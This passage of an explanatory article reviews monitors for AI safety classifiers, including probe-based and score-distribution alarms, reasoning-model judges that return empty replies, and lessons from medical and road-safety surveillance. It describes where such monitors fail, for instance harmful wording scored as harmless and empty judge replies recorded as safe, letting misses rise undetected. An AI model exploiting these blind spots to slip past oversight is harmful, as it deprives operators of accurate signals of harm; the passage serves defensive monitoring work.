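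Grouping reports by the date of the conversation creates a different error. The latest weeks always look safer than they were because some reports about them haven't arrived yet. The operator can correct for this by dividing the number of reports received so far by the share that has usually arrived by then. If 2 reports have arrived about the current week, and 20% usually arrive by this point, the estimate is 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10. This estimate is very uncertain, and it will be too high if publicity has led people to report sooner than before.

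Even one report can be a useful lead. If it contains wording that the classifier scores as harmless, staff can search passed traffic for similar conversations, count them, and add the wording to the fixed tests. Outside information can also expose a problem internal monitoring missed. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, a tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models. The company closed the route within hours of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks.

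## Experiments on monitors for AI safeguards

Live traffic rarely shows how quickly a monitor detects a rise in harm, because the operator seldom knows when harm rose. Researchers therefore add harmful material to recorded traffic, starting at a known moment and at a known rate, and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. They measure its false-alarm rate by running it on the same kind of traffic without the added material. Most of the monitors below need labels only before they start running. If they worked well, an operator could do much less of the extensive auditing needed to count rare misses.

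### Probes inside the safety classifier

Sandoval and Topcu built a monitor, Regime-Conditional Verification, to find the misses that a block count can't reveal. It reads the classifier's internal state, the several thousand numbers the network computes just before its verdict. These numbers can hold more information about a text than the verdict uses. For example, a conversation may get a "safe" verdict even though its numbers resemble those of conversations the classifier wrongly passed earlier.

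A probe, here a logistic regression on those numbers, turns the resemblance into a probability that the verdict is correct. It learns from examples with known answers, which Sandoval and Topcu took from a language model applying a written policy. That model agreed with human labels on 93% of the items in the dataset they later used for monitoring. They fitted separate probes for safe and unsafe verdicts because a wrong safe verdict misses harm, while a wrong unsafe verdict blocks something harmless. In all 60 paired comparisons, separate probes brought the corrected verdicts closer to the policy than a single shared probe did.

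The system reverses a verdict if the probability that it is correct falls below 0.5. Across three classifiers and two datasets, these reversals caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had passed. To monitor traffic, the system separately counts the items with a probability below 0.5 and those below 0.95, then runs a test much like a CUSUM on each count. The 0.95 count provides the sensitivity because it includes verdicts that look only slightly doubtful.

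Sandoval and Topcu also tried a probe that used only the classifier's confidence score. It caught between 3% and 70% of the missed items, and fewer than the full probe in every combination. With Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, it caught 10% of the misses in one dataset, while the full probe caught 35%. The classifier evidently rates many missed items as safe with high confidence. An audit that focuses on conversations just below the blocking threshold may therefore find far fewer misses than in the invented operator's case, where the top 1% of scores contained 80% of them. An operator with access to the classifier's internal state could instead focus its audit on conversations that the probe flags as likely misses.

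### A gradual rise in harmful material

For their main test of the monitor, Sandoval and Topcu used Llama Guard 3 and WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and replies. They kept ten categories of material, including fraud and disinformation, out of the probes' training data. Each test stream began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000, the chance that an item came from one of the unseen categories rose linearly from zero to 30%. They ran the test ten times for each category, and the alarm went off in all 100 runs. At the time of the alarm, the unseen category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, and the medians for individual categories ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%.

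The number of misses before a typical alarm can be estimated from the ramp. The added category's share reaches 11.5% after about 7,300 items (0.115 ÷ 0.30 × 19,000). Its average share up to that point is half of that, so about 420 of the items came from the added category. Most of these were not misses, because each category mixed unsafe and harmless material and the classifier blocked some of the unsafe items. Sandoval and Topcu report that the classifier missed between 10.5% and 40.9%, depending on the category. If these are percentages of all the added items, a typical alarm came after 44 to 171 additional misses. If they are percentages of only the unsafe items, the number is smaller.

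The invented operator's safeguard would let through that many additional misses in one to four days, but the monitor might not sound an alarm by then, because detection depends on how common the misses are. In the experiments, additional misses made up between 1.2% and 4.7% of traffic when the alarm sounded. The operator's 300 additional misses make up 0.003% of its traffic, so they are 400 to 1,600 times rarer. Even the operator's hazardous requests, most of which it blocks, make up only 0.15% of its traffic, about one seventy-seventh of the median share at the alarm.

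More traffic doesn't easily make up for this. The test is designed to ignore any increase that could be an error in its own baseline, which Sandoval and Topcu estimate from the first 2,000 items. If 10% of ordinary items fall below the 0.95 mark, that estimate has a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. At the 99% level they use, the score tends to climb only after the share of items below the mark rises by about 1.6 points. To respond to a rise of 0.003 points, the test would need a baseline of about 540 million conversations, or a year of the operator's traffic, and ordinary use would have to stay the same throughout. The monitor is more promising for a narrow stream in which harm is common, such as conversations on one dangerous topic.

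False alarms would also be a problem at this scale. The monitor gave 14 false alarms in 90 clean streams, or 15.6%, within the 30% that Sandoval and Topcu allowed. The invented operator handles 19,000 conversations in about 19 minutes, so with the same thresholds it would get a false alarm roughly every two hours. The true rate is uncertain because all 90 streams were rearrangements of one recording.

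### Comparison with simpler monitors

In an appendix, Sandoval and Topcu compare their monitor with two that use only the classifier's output. One uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how far recent scores have moved from an earlier set. The other, ATC, counts low-confidence verdicts.

| Monitor | Runs with an alarm | Median share of added material at the alarm | False alarms in 90 clean streams |
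|---|---|---|---|
| Regime-Conditional Verification | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| KS on the classifier's scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| ATC | Not reported | Not reported | 90 |

The KS monitor's median alarm came about 1,200 items later, but it gave no false alarms, even though its designers had allowed it the same 30%. A lower threshold might therefore have closed the gap. So the comparison gives little reason to think that the internal state makes a better alarm than the scores do, though the internal state clearly helps to find individual misses. The comparison also lacks a chart of the block count, which might have worked too because the classifier probably blocked some of the added material.

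ATC failed because low-confidence verdicts rose from 6.1% of the traffic used to set its threshold to 7.3% of the later clean traffic. This 1.2-point rise occurred without any added harm, yet it is as large as the additional misses at the alarm in the category where the fewest items slipped past. A monitor for live traffic has to tolerate such changes, but more tolerance makes it less sensitive to real misses.

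Sandoval and Topcu found a different weakness when they introduced several categories one after another. After each alarm, they labelled some of the traffic and updated the probes. If the updated system met their standard, they added the new category to the monitor's baseline at the share it had reached. In two of the five sequences, a later category triggered no alarm. One of these categories was fraud, which had triggered an alarm in all ten runs when it appeared alone. By then, material from earlier rises made up more than half of the baseline. Steiner and colleagues described a similar problem in hospital charts. It is unknown whether the undetected categories caused many misses, because new labels are added only after an alarm.

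### Changes in the distribution of scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a preprint by a single author, tests the KS method on four safety classifiers. The monitor keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed reference set. For each possible score x, let F(x) be the share of items that score x or less. The statistic is

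D = largest value over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 95% of the reference items score below 0.2 but only 70% of recent items do, D is at least 0.25. The alarm goes off when D exceeds a threshold set using unchanged traffic.

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered collections, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known jailbreaks. Leong counted a detection as valid only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without the change produced no alarm. The monitor made a valid detection in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. It responded to the change in every run, but in the other 106 it also gave an alarm before the change, on the unchanged stream, or both. With the shorter window, valid alarms came an average of 40 prompts after the change.

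The delay depended on the combination of classifier and prompt type. For paraphrased prompts, it averaged 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small classifier that Leong had trained, and 86 with Google's ShieldGemma. For harmful prompts with a string of attack text at the end, DeBERTa was slower, averaging 37 prompts compared with 28 for ShieldGemma. Operators therefore can't use a delay measured on someone else's classifier to estimate the delay on their own.

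These short delays also depend on an abrupt change, after which every prompt came from the altered collection. Leong separately simulated streams in which only a constant fraction of prompts changed. The KS monitor detected the change in at least 80% of runs only when the fraction reached 20%. A CUSUM did so at 4%, the lowest fraction simulated, after about 930 prompts, of which about 37 would have been altered. The simulation favours both methods because it draws the altered scores from a simple bell-shaped distribution and starts each monitor at the moment of the change.

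Leong cautions that the main experiment tests whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The altered prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would give the harmful prompts higher scores and set off the alarm. An operator would see the same change in its block count. If new wording instead led the classifier to score harmful prompts like ordinary harmless ones, the distribution of scores would barely move, and misses would rise without setting off the KS monitor.

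An accident in the experiment showed that an alarm is weak evidence of harm. One collection placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the software cut every text after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300 texts. The monitor still made a valid detection in 143 of the 160 runs with this collection (89%), slightly above its overall average. For most of these texts, it was responding to an unusual kind of writing rather than to harm.

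Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. Leong set the alarm threshold on prompts from one source and then ran the monitor on harmless prompts from five, including code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%, so the problem could be corrected, at least for the one classifier tested. How the CUSUM behaves on mixed traffic remains unclear. Its false-alarm rate rose to about 100% in one run but hardly changed in another, going from 6.1% to 6.6%. If the first result is right, the CUSUM's apparent advantage in detecting small changes would be of little use.

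### Judges that return no score

Leong also found a failure in monitors that use a reasoning model, a language model that writes hidden working before its answer. Operators often limit how many tokens (pieces of words) a model may produce, because each one costs money. The hidden working counts towards this limit, and if it uses up all the tokens, the model returns an empty reply.

Leong asked three reasoning models from 2025, o3, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-pro, to each rate the risk of 100 prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score. With a limit of 500, two returned 100 valid scores and one returned 99, and all three separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones perfectly.

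An operator's results depend on how its software handles empty replies. Leong's software initially scored them as 1.0, meaning unsafe. In an early comparison, 12 of 31 models therefore appeared to rate every prompt as unsafe, and Leong at first suspected their training was the cause. Software that recorded empty replies as safe would make the opposite error and let every harmful prompt pass.

An intermediate limit could be more misleading than a very low one, because a quick check on harmless prompts would not reveal the problem. For o3, half of the replies to simple harmless prompts were valid at 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with attack text at the end needed 117 tokens to reach the same level. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve implies valid scores for nearly all the harmless prompts, but only 13% of the harmful ones received a score. If an operator cut its judge's limit from 500 tokens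 to 80, its software recorded empty replies as safe, and live traffic resembled those prompts, the judged harm rate would fall by about 87% with no change in real harm.

The gap may be a different size in other settings. Leong measured it on one model with one set of instructions, and the harmful prompts differed from the harmless ones in length as well as content. The remedy doesn't depend on the exact figures. An operator can record an empty reply as a missing score, chart the share of missing scores, and regularly test the judge on known harmful conversations under the same limit it has in live use.

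### Estimating errors without labels

Before Regime-Conditional Verification, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used a second model's estimates of a model's errors to monitor it. Their paper, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, extends the alarm that Podkopaev and Ramdas had designed for labelled data. They train an error estimator on labelled cases and choose a threshold above which it flags a case as a likely serious error. After deployment, they track the share of flagged cases. The estimator doesn't have to predict the exact size of each error, as long as it usually ranks serious errors above minor ones.

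Their guarantee rests on an inequality:

share of serious errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged wrongly

The difference on the right is the share of cases that are both flagged and truly serious, so it can't exceed the share of all serious errors. Without labels, we can count how many cases the estimator flags, but not how many of those flags are wrong. Amoukou and colleagues use the share of wrong flags in the original labelled data instead, and assume that the average share since launch never rises above it. If it does, perhaps because harmless users change what they ask about, the alarm may go off without any increase in serious errors.

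The assumption limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects a real rise. If the estimator fails to flag a new kind of error, the left side of the inequality rises while the right side stays flat. One of the researchers' tests largely avoided this difficulty. They trained an image model that performed poorly on photographs of men with blond hair, then increased the share of such photographs. The error estimator came from a random part of the same image collection, so its data probably included examples of that group. A safeguard has no such examples when the wording is entirely new. Sandoval and Topcu ran a harder test in this respect by excluding the added categories from the probes' training.

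In constructed tests on tabular data such as house prices and credit records, Amoukou and colleagues' method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, which supports using them to rank errors rather than measure them.

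Getting an actual error rate from Sandoval and Topcu's probes requires a stronger condition, which is that the probe is calibrated to current traffic. This means that, of the verdicts the probe rates 90% likely to be correct, 90% are correct. Sandoval and Topcu prove that the average of a calibrated probe's estimates equals the true rate of wrong verdicts, but they note that a change in traffic can break the calibration. The estimate is therefore least dependable when traffic changes, which is when the operator most needs it, so an alarm is better treated as a reason to label some conversations than as a measurement.

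*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025) introduces D3M, a method that uses disagreement between predictive models. Such methods rely on the idea that models which fit the original data equally well should agree on familiar cases but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, in which case at least some of them must be wrong. The paper reports few false alarms when a change in the data does not reduce performance, and gives bounds on how much data the method needs to detect a change that does. It tests the method on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records.

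Disagreement can reveal an error only if the models don't all make the same one. Every version of a classifier trained on the same examples could miss a new disguise for a harmful request, so they would all label it safe. Any monitor that uses only inputs and model outputs also depends on the correct answer for a given input staying the same. If a company replaces its chatbot with one that can give dangerous detail in reply to a question that used to be harmless, harm per miss rises, but a monitor that checks only users' questions would detect no change.

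### An alarm for one conversation and an alarm for a rate

Some monitors are instead meant to stop a single harmful conversation. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study one that receives a safety score after each step of a model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold by risk control, which uses labelled examples to keep a chosen kind of error below a chosen rate.

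Suppose the operator wants to interrupt no more than 5% of safe conversations and has n safe ones with labels. For a candidate threshold, let r be the share of these that it would wrongly interrupt. The basic version of the method picks the highest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × r + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.05

With 99 labelled conversations, the threshold may interrupt at most four. The additional 1/(n + 1) allows for the next conversation, whose score the operator hasn't seen. The limit holds on average over possible sets of labelled examples. A stricter version keeps the error rate below the limit with a chosen high probability, but its lower threshold catches fewer harmful conversations.

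In the experiments, the simple threshold controlled false alarms and usually gave correct alarms earlier than a more complex method. How much harm it caught depended on the scores. It caught nearly all harmful replies in one dataset when the scorer was trained for that task, but every method caught less than 80% when Llama Guard scored conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful replies.

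A monitor can do this job well and still be a poor measure of whether a service is getting worse. If the invented operator applied a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% catch rate to its passed traffic, the monitor would interrupt about 499,000 harmless conversations each week. Because of these false alarms, a doubling of misses would raise total alarms by only 0.05%. As with any automated judge, people would have to label a sample of the flagged conversations to detect the change.

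The guarantee also depends on the labelled examples and the live conversations coming from the same distribution. New wording or a new kind of user can change the distribution of live conversations. The monitor may then catch a smaller share of harmful conversations, and the method would not detect that the threshold had become unsuitable. Schirmer and colleagues solve the problem of when to interrupt a conversation, so an operator using their method still needs a separate check on the rate of harm over time.

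### From constructed changes to live traffic

Constructed changes can rule out monitors. ATC gave an alarm on every clean stream, so in that form it would have been useless on live traffic, however quickly it responded to harm. Constructed changes also allow a fair comparison of two monitors, since both receive the same items in the same order.

These experiments cannot show how often an alarm would be right in practice, because the experimenter decides how often harm rises. Regime-Conditional Verification gave an alarm in every stream with added material and in 15.6% of clean ones. At those rates, an alarm would be right 87% of the time if a rise of that kind occurred in half of all periods, but only about 6% of the time if it occurred in one period in a hundred. Nobody has measured which of these frequencies is closer to the real one for a deployed chatbot.

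Amoukou and colleagues came closer to natural conditions by using US census data. They trained models to predict income from one state's data for 2014 and applied them to other places and to years up to 2018. Their monitor detected 48% of the harmful changes, compared with 83% in the constructed tests, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. The detection rate may have fallen partly because the census test defined harm more broadly, counting any increase in error, however small. Even so, the absence of an alarm would have been weak evidence that a model still worked well. Although the differences between populations were natural, the researchers chose when each change began.

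The published tests differ most from a working safeguard in how common the added harm is and how fast it arrives. Sandoval and Topcu reached a 30% share of added harm over 19,000 items, whereas the decay that Piet and colleagues measured took nine months. An operator can run a more realistic test on several months of recorded traffic that its safeguard passed. Each week, it could replace a few harmless conversations with harmful ones the safeguard is known to miss, slowly increasing the number to 300 a week. If the monitor gives no alarm, the operator can raise the number until it does. The operator would then know roughly how large a rise the monitor could fail to detect, at least for harm that resembles the known misses.

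## Evidence from medicine, roads and online platforms

In medicine and on the roads, researchers can study real harm whose size and timing no experimenter chose. If the records survive, statisticians can run a monitor on them and find the date it would have raised an alarm.

### Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered patients for more than twenty years before his arrest in 1998. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, most of them older women. A health authority that tracked only exposure, in this case the number of patients on his list, would have seen nothing unusual.

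Richard Baker, a professor who audited Shipman's work, measured the outcome instead. He compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice with the number expected from other local doctors' experience. Among people aged 65 or over, the excess by 1998 was 175 women and 49 men. The inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in this age group a year later.

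Nobody made this comparison while Shipman was working. Spiegelhalter and Best, drawing on an analysis published in 2003, conclude that a risk-adjusted CUSUM could have raised an alarm at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2024) puts the number of deaths by then at around 40. The true number may have been higher, because Spiegelhalter and Best describe a woman killed in January 1986 as the 65th victim. On that count, 196 of the 260 confirmed and probable victims died after the alarm would have sounded.

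The choice of alarm threshold hardly matters here, although statisticians made it after the murders had come to light, and a threshold chosen in hindsight can make any method look quick. Spiegelhalter's chart shows three thresholds, for error probabilities of one in a hundred, one in ten thousand and one in a million, and the score for female patients crossed even the strictest in 1985.

The score is calculated like a CUSUM for a doubled rate, except that it can fall below zero, and the three thresholds are 4.6, 9.2 and 13.8. If a doctor's patients die at exactly twice the expected rate, the score reaches these thresholds after about 12, 24 and 36 excess deaths. Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest makes errors ten thousand times rarer and triples the excess deaths before an alarm, but the alarm still comes early in a career like Shipman's.

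This reply doesn't address the choice of outcome. The analysts counted deaths of older people at home or in the practice because they already knew how Shipman had killed. A monitoring system designed in advance would also have had to cover all of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales.

The Shipman inquiry commissioned a team at Imperial College London to test such a system on 1,009 doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. Spiegelhalter told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry into baby deaths at a Chester hospital, that all 11 had triggered an alarm before Shipman did. The neonatologist Edile Murdoch said in a statement to the same inquiry that the pilot would have drawn attention to Shipman about 18 months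 before anyone raised concerns. That is far less than 13 years, but the pilot could not have detected anything before 1993, when its data began.

If 11 in every 1,008 innocent doctors set off an alarm, a national system would have flagged about 295 of them over the seven years. The number depends heavily on the settings. *Following Shipman* (2003), the team's own paper, reports that 33 of the same 1,009 doctors crossed a threshold designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations. The team had already adjusted for large differences between practices that it could not measure. Death rates adjusted for patients' ages still varied more than thirtyfold between doctors.

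A further obstacle was a proposal to register patients with practices instead of individual doctors. If one doctor in a practice of five doubles the death rate among a fifth of its patients, the practice's rate rises by only 20%, too little for a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling.

### Child heart surgery at Bristol

The Bristol Royal Infirmary was one of 12 major English centres that operated on children with congenital heart disease. The exposure was the number of operations, and the outcome was death within 30 days. For open-heart operations on children under one, mortality at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 was about double that of the other centres. Based on data from one national register, the excess was about 19 deaths.

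Spiegelhalter, who led the statisticians at the public inquiry into these deaths, told the Thirlwall Inquiry that they had worked with seven datasets on mortality and that no two agreed. The datasets differed even on how many operations the surgeons had performed. But the other 11 centres had fairly similar results, and Bristol's mortality was well above theirs whichever dataset the team used. An excess that large can be detected despite considerable error in the counts of deaths and operations, but a rise of 20% might have gone undetected.

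The Bristol Inquiry lists six principal sources of data that existed at the time, including national hospital statistics, a register kept by the surgeons' professional society and the surgeons' own logs. Spiegelhalter said that a good monitoring system would have raised an alarm substantially earlier than anyone did.

The team compared Bristol with other hospitals. Comparing it with its own past could have misled them, because child heart surgery was becoming safer everywhere. Mortality at the English centres combined fell from 12% in 1991–95 to 4% in 1999–2002. A hospital that stayed at 12% throughout would have ended up with three times the mortality of its peers, but its own chart would have shown no rise. An AI company that compares its safeguard only with last year's version can't see whether it has fallen behind in the same way, and it rarely has 11 competitors that publish the same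 measure for comparison.

### Three monitors at one hospital

A real worsening is much harder to recognise in a small unit. A second *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (Spiegelhalter, 2025) examines the neonatal unit at the Countess of Chester Hospital, the subject of the Thirlwall Inquiry. The unit recorded 1, 3, 3, 2 and 3 deaths in the years 2010 to 2014, and 8 in 2015.

Deaths averaged 2.4 a year over the first five years. If the underlying rate were exactly 2.4, the Poisson probability of 8 or more deaths in a year would be about 0.003. But that average is based on only 12 deaths, and when Spiegelhalter allowed for the uncertainty in the rate, the probability rose to 0.008. By convention, a probability below 0.025 triggers an alert, which calls for a closer look, and one below 0.001 triggers an alarm. The 8 deaths therefore trigger an alert but not an alarm. The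 UK has about 150 neonatal units, so chance alone would produce a result this unusual in about one of them every year.

Three monitoring systems would have treated these deaths differently:

| System | Design | Result for 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Care Quality Commission, England's hospital regulator | Quarterly screening of about 10,000 mortality indicators | No outlier flagged |
| MBRRACE, a national audit of baby deaths | Annual comparison of units | Rate more than 10% above average, published in 2017 |
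| MOSS, a prototype warning system | Continuous monitoring of full-term births in each unit | Alert around August or September 2015, had it existed |

The regulator's system flagged only extreme results, because with so many indicators a looser threshold would have overwhelmed its staff. The audit identified the hospital, but it placed about 30% of all units in the same category. Only MOSS would have given a local warning in time to act, and it excludes premature babies. All three systems were arguably working as designed. An operator that sets a strict threshold because it runs many monitors should expect to miss a case like this one, unless it also runs a more sensitive monitor locally, where staff can check alerts quickly.

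### US road deaths in 2020

Americans drove less in 2020 because of the pandemic, and more of them died on the roads. Exposure fell instead of staying flat, but the case still shows why a count of deaths needs a denominator. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, counted 38,824 deaths, the most since 2007. The agency's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Crashes* gives the increase over 2019 as 6.8%. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles rose from 1.11 to 1.34, or 21%. At the 2019 rate, about 32,000 people would have died over the miles driven in 2020, so the higher rate accounts for more than 6,000 deaths.

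AASHTO Journal's *While Overall Traffic Fatalities Down, Fatality Rate Rises* reports that 8,870 people died in the second quarter of 2020, 3.3% fewer than in the same quarter of 2019. Driving had fallen by more than that, so deaths per mile rose. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. traffic deaths fell 2% in 2019* (2020) reported the higher fatality rate at the start of October, when deaths for the year to date were still down. Anyone following the rate therefore had a warning months before the annual total showed a rise.

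Dividing road deaths into exposure, risk and consequence, as Nilsson does, shows where the danger increased. AASHTO Journal reports that miles driven fell 11%, and the other changes can be calculated from NHTSA's figures.

| Factor | Change from 2019 to 2020 |
|---|---|
| Miles driven | −11% |
| People injured per mile | −6% |
| Deaths per person injured | +28% |
| Deaths | +7% |

Injuries became slightly rarer per mile, but deaths rose from about 13 to about 17 for every 1,000 people injured. An authority that tracked only crashes or injuries would have reported a safer year, since police-reported crashes fell by 22% and injuries by 17%. For an AI safeguard, the equivalent is a rise in harm per miss. Part of the 28% rise may be an artefact, however, because the injury total is estimated from police reports. If people were less likely to report minor crashes during the pandemic, the true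 number of injuries fell by less than 17%.

Researchers mostly attribute the rise to changed behaviour. In its early analysis, NHTSA identified impaired driving, speeding and failure to wear a seat belt. Land Line's *Traffic deaths up in 2020, down for large trucks* reports that deaths rose 14% in alcohol-impaired crashes, 17% in speeding-related crashes and 21% among vehicle occupants thrown from their seats. Many experts believe emptier roads encouraged people to drive faster and more recklessly.

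A change in who was driving could have produced some of the same figures. If cautious people stayed at home and reckless ones kept driving, deaths per mile would rise even if no individual drove differently. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need the miles driven by each kind of driver in both years, which a national total does not include. Failure to wear a seat belt is some evidence for either explanation, because a driver may have stopped wearing one or may never have worn one.

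The denominator, miles driven, was also less certain than the count of deaths. NHTSA first estimated 38,680 deaths, a 13.2% fall in miles and a rate of 1.37 deaths per 100 million miles. The later count of deaths was slightly higher, but the rate fell to 1.34 because people had driven more than first estimated. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, counts deaths differently. According to Land Line's *Traffic fatalities up in 2020 despite VMT going down* (2021), it counted 42,060 deaths and calculated a rate of 1.49, 24% higher than in 2019. The two organisations' death counts differ by more than 3,000, but their figures for the rise in the rate differ by only three percentage points, because each used the same definition in both years.

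### Prevalence and user surveys at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes the prevalence of rule-breaking content that its enforcement failed to stop. Another measure of harm became public in November 2023, when Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testified to a US Senate subcommittee (transcript in Hendrix, 2023). Béjar had returned to the company in 2019 as a consultant on Instagram's well-being team, partly because his teenage daughter and her friends were receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram.

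His team surveyed users directly with a recurring questionnaire called Bad Emotional Experience Feedback, which covered about 238,000 people and asked about the previous seven days, according to The Record. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 51% of Instagram users said they'd had a bad or harmful experience in that week. Among users under 16, 26% recalled a bad experience from seeing hostility towards someone's race, religion or identity, and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles*.

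Percentages like these can be correct alongside a prevalence far below 1%, because prevalence is a share of views and the survey result is a share of people over a week. Suppose that one view in 2,000 goes to violating content, a prevalence of 0.05%, and that each person views 1,000 items a week. If violating content is spread evenly, the share of people who see at least one such item in a week is

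1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 = 39%

The time window matters as much as the unit. The same prevalence gives 7% over one day and 86% over four weeks. If a small group of users sees most of the violating content, all three figures are lower, and that group sees much more of it than you would expect from the prevalence.

The definitions also differ, because reviewers measure prevalence against Meta's rules while surveyed users decide for themselves what was bad. Fortune (2023) reports that Béjar wanted Meta to act on harassment and unwanted advances even where they do not clearly violate a policy, and notes that vulgar sexual messages to children do not necessarily violate one. Michigan Public reports that only 2% of users who reported harmful posts had the content taken down. Some of the posts left up may have broken the rules, but many probably did not. If harassers learn to stay within the rules,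 users' experiences can worsen while prevalence stays flat or falls.

Surveys have errors too. Rappler quotes Béjar's written testimony that the research team revised its estimate for unwanted advances among 13- to 15-year-olds to a likely 13%. People may misremember when something happened, and those who had a bad week may be more willing to answer. Prevalence has the advantage that trained reviewers can apply the same written definition every quarter, as long as the company doesn't change it.

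A Meta spokeswoman replied to the testimony in general terms, telling reporters that countless people inside and outside the company worked every day to keep young people safe online. Meta had said earlier that its incentives match its users' because it knows they do not want to see harmful material, according to ABC 17 News' *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*. Neither statement explains why the two measures differ so much.

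Béjar's figures measure harm in one period, so they can't show whether it rose. Meta could detect a rise by repeating the survey with the same questions. With 238,000 random respondents, an estimate of 13% has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, so an increase to 13.5% would be much larger than sampling error. Changes in who answers would be a bigger problem than sample size.

### Who counts the harm and the exposure

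The cases differ in who supplies the two halves of the harm rate.

| Field | Outcome | Who records the outcome | Who counts exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors in England | Death | Death registration system | Health service, from patient lists |
| US roads | Death in a crash | Police and NHTSA | Federal Highway Administration |
| Instagram, prevalence | Breach of Meta's rules | Meta | Meta |
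| Instagram, survey | Bad experience, as the user judges it | Users, through Meta's survey | Meta |
| AI chatbots | Harmful reply, as the company defines it | Usually the company | The company |

People seldom disagree about whether a death happened, even when they dispute its cause, and the law requires someone to register it. Shipman could write a false cause on a certificate, but he could not keep the death out of the records, and those records were enough for Baker's comparison. When an AI safeguard misses a hazardous request, no outside body has a record of it unless a victim comes forward. AI companies also have no agreed definition of a harmful reply, so two of them could report the same miss rate for safeguards of very different quality.

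For roads, one federal agency counts deaths and another estimates miles driven, and neither operates the cars. An AI company supplies its own counts of harms and conversations, and it can change either count by changing the definition. Béjar told senators that Meta "was grading its own homework". He proposed requiring Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, to disclose the survey results on every earnings call. Compulsory publication would help outsiders follow the trend, but they would still depend on the company's choice of questions and respondents.

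Even good records reveal a rise in harm only if someone has the job of combining them. NHTSA routinely calculates deaths per mile, so the 2020 rise became public within months. Nobody had that job for family doctors, so the Imperial team had to link several official datasets to obtain a death rate for each doctor, and it could do so only from 1993 onwards. Spiegelhalter argues that the unit concerned cannot be left to decide whether to act on a signal, because units are capable of "considerable self-deception about emerging problems". He recommends explicit thresholds, with actions agreed in advance for when a unit crosses them.

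A monitoring system can also stop running even if it works. The Care Quality Commission's system, which Spiegelhalter helped to design in 2007, flagged serious problems at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire almost as soon as it began. It stopped at the start of the Covid pandemic, and as far as he knew in January 2025, nobody had restarted it. A similar system at Imperial College had closed too.

Adult heart surgery in Britain had most of these conditions for a time. Surgeons standardised their data and published death rates for each hospital and each surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Spiegelhalter told the Thirlwall Inquiry that it now makes very little difference where in the country a patient has the operation. Publication may not be the only cause, since surgery was improving anyway. But he added that comparing results across centres had greatly reduced the variation between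 them in the United States too.

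## Published harm rates and repeated tests of AI chatbots

AI chatbots have no shared records like those of the heart surgeons. To judge whether chatbots have become more dangerous, outsiders have to combine the figures that companies choose to publish with tests by campaign groups. Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework for this kind of incomplete data.

### The trajectory framework

An analyst using the framework begins with a precise question: who is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm in two successive periods. Each estimate gets a tier according to its evidence:

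- Tier 1 is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as a register of crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey.
- Tier 3 is a plausible range supplied by experts.
- Tier 4 means giving no estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. The class depends only on the direction of the two trends.

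| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate flat | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating | Mitigating |
| Exposure flat | Escalating | No class | Receding |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Concentrating | Receding |

Escalating cases call for an urgent response, Concentrating cases for protection of the people still exposed, Mitigating cases for continued monitoring, and Receding cases for little or no new action. Some of the labels fit badly when the harm rate is flat. If use triples and harm triples with it, the case counts as Mitigating, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as a sign that safeguards are working. The classes also don't show the scale of harm, so the analyst has to report the estimates alongside them.

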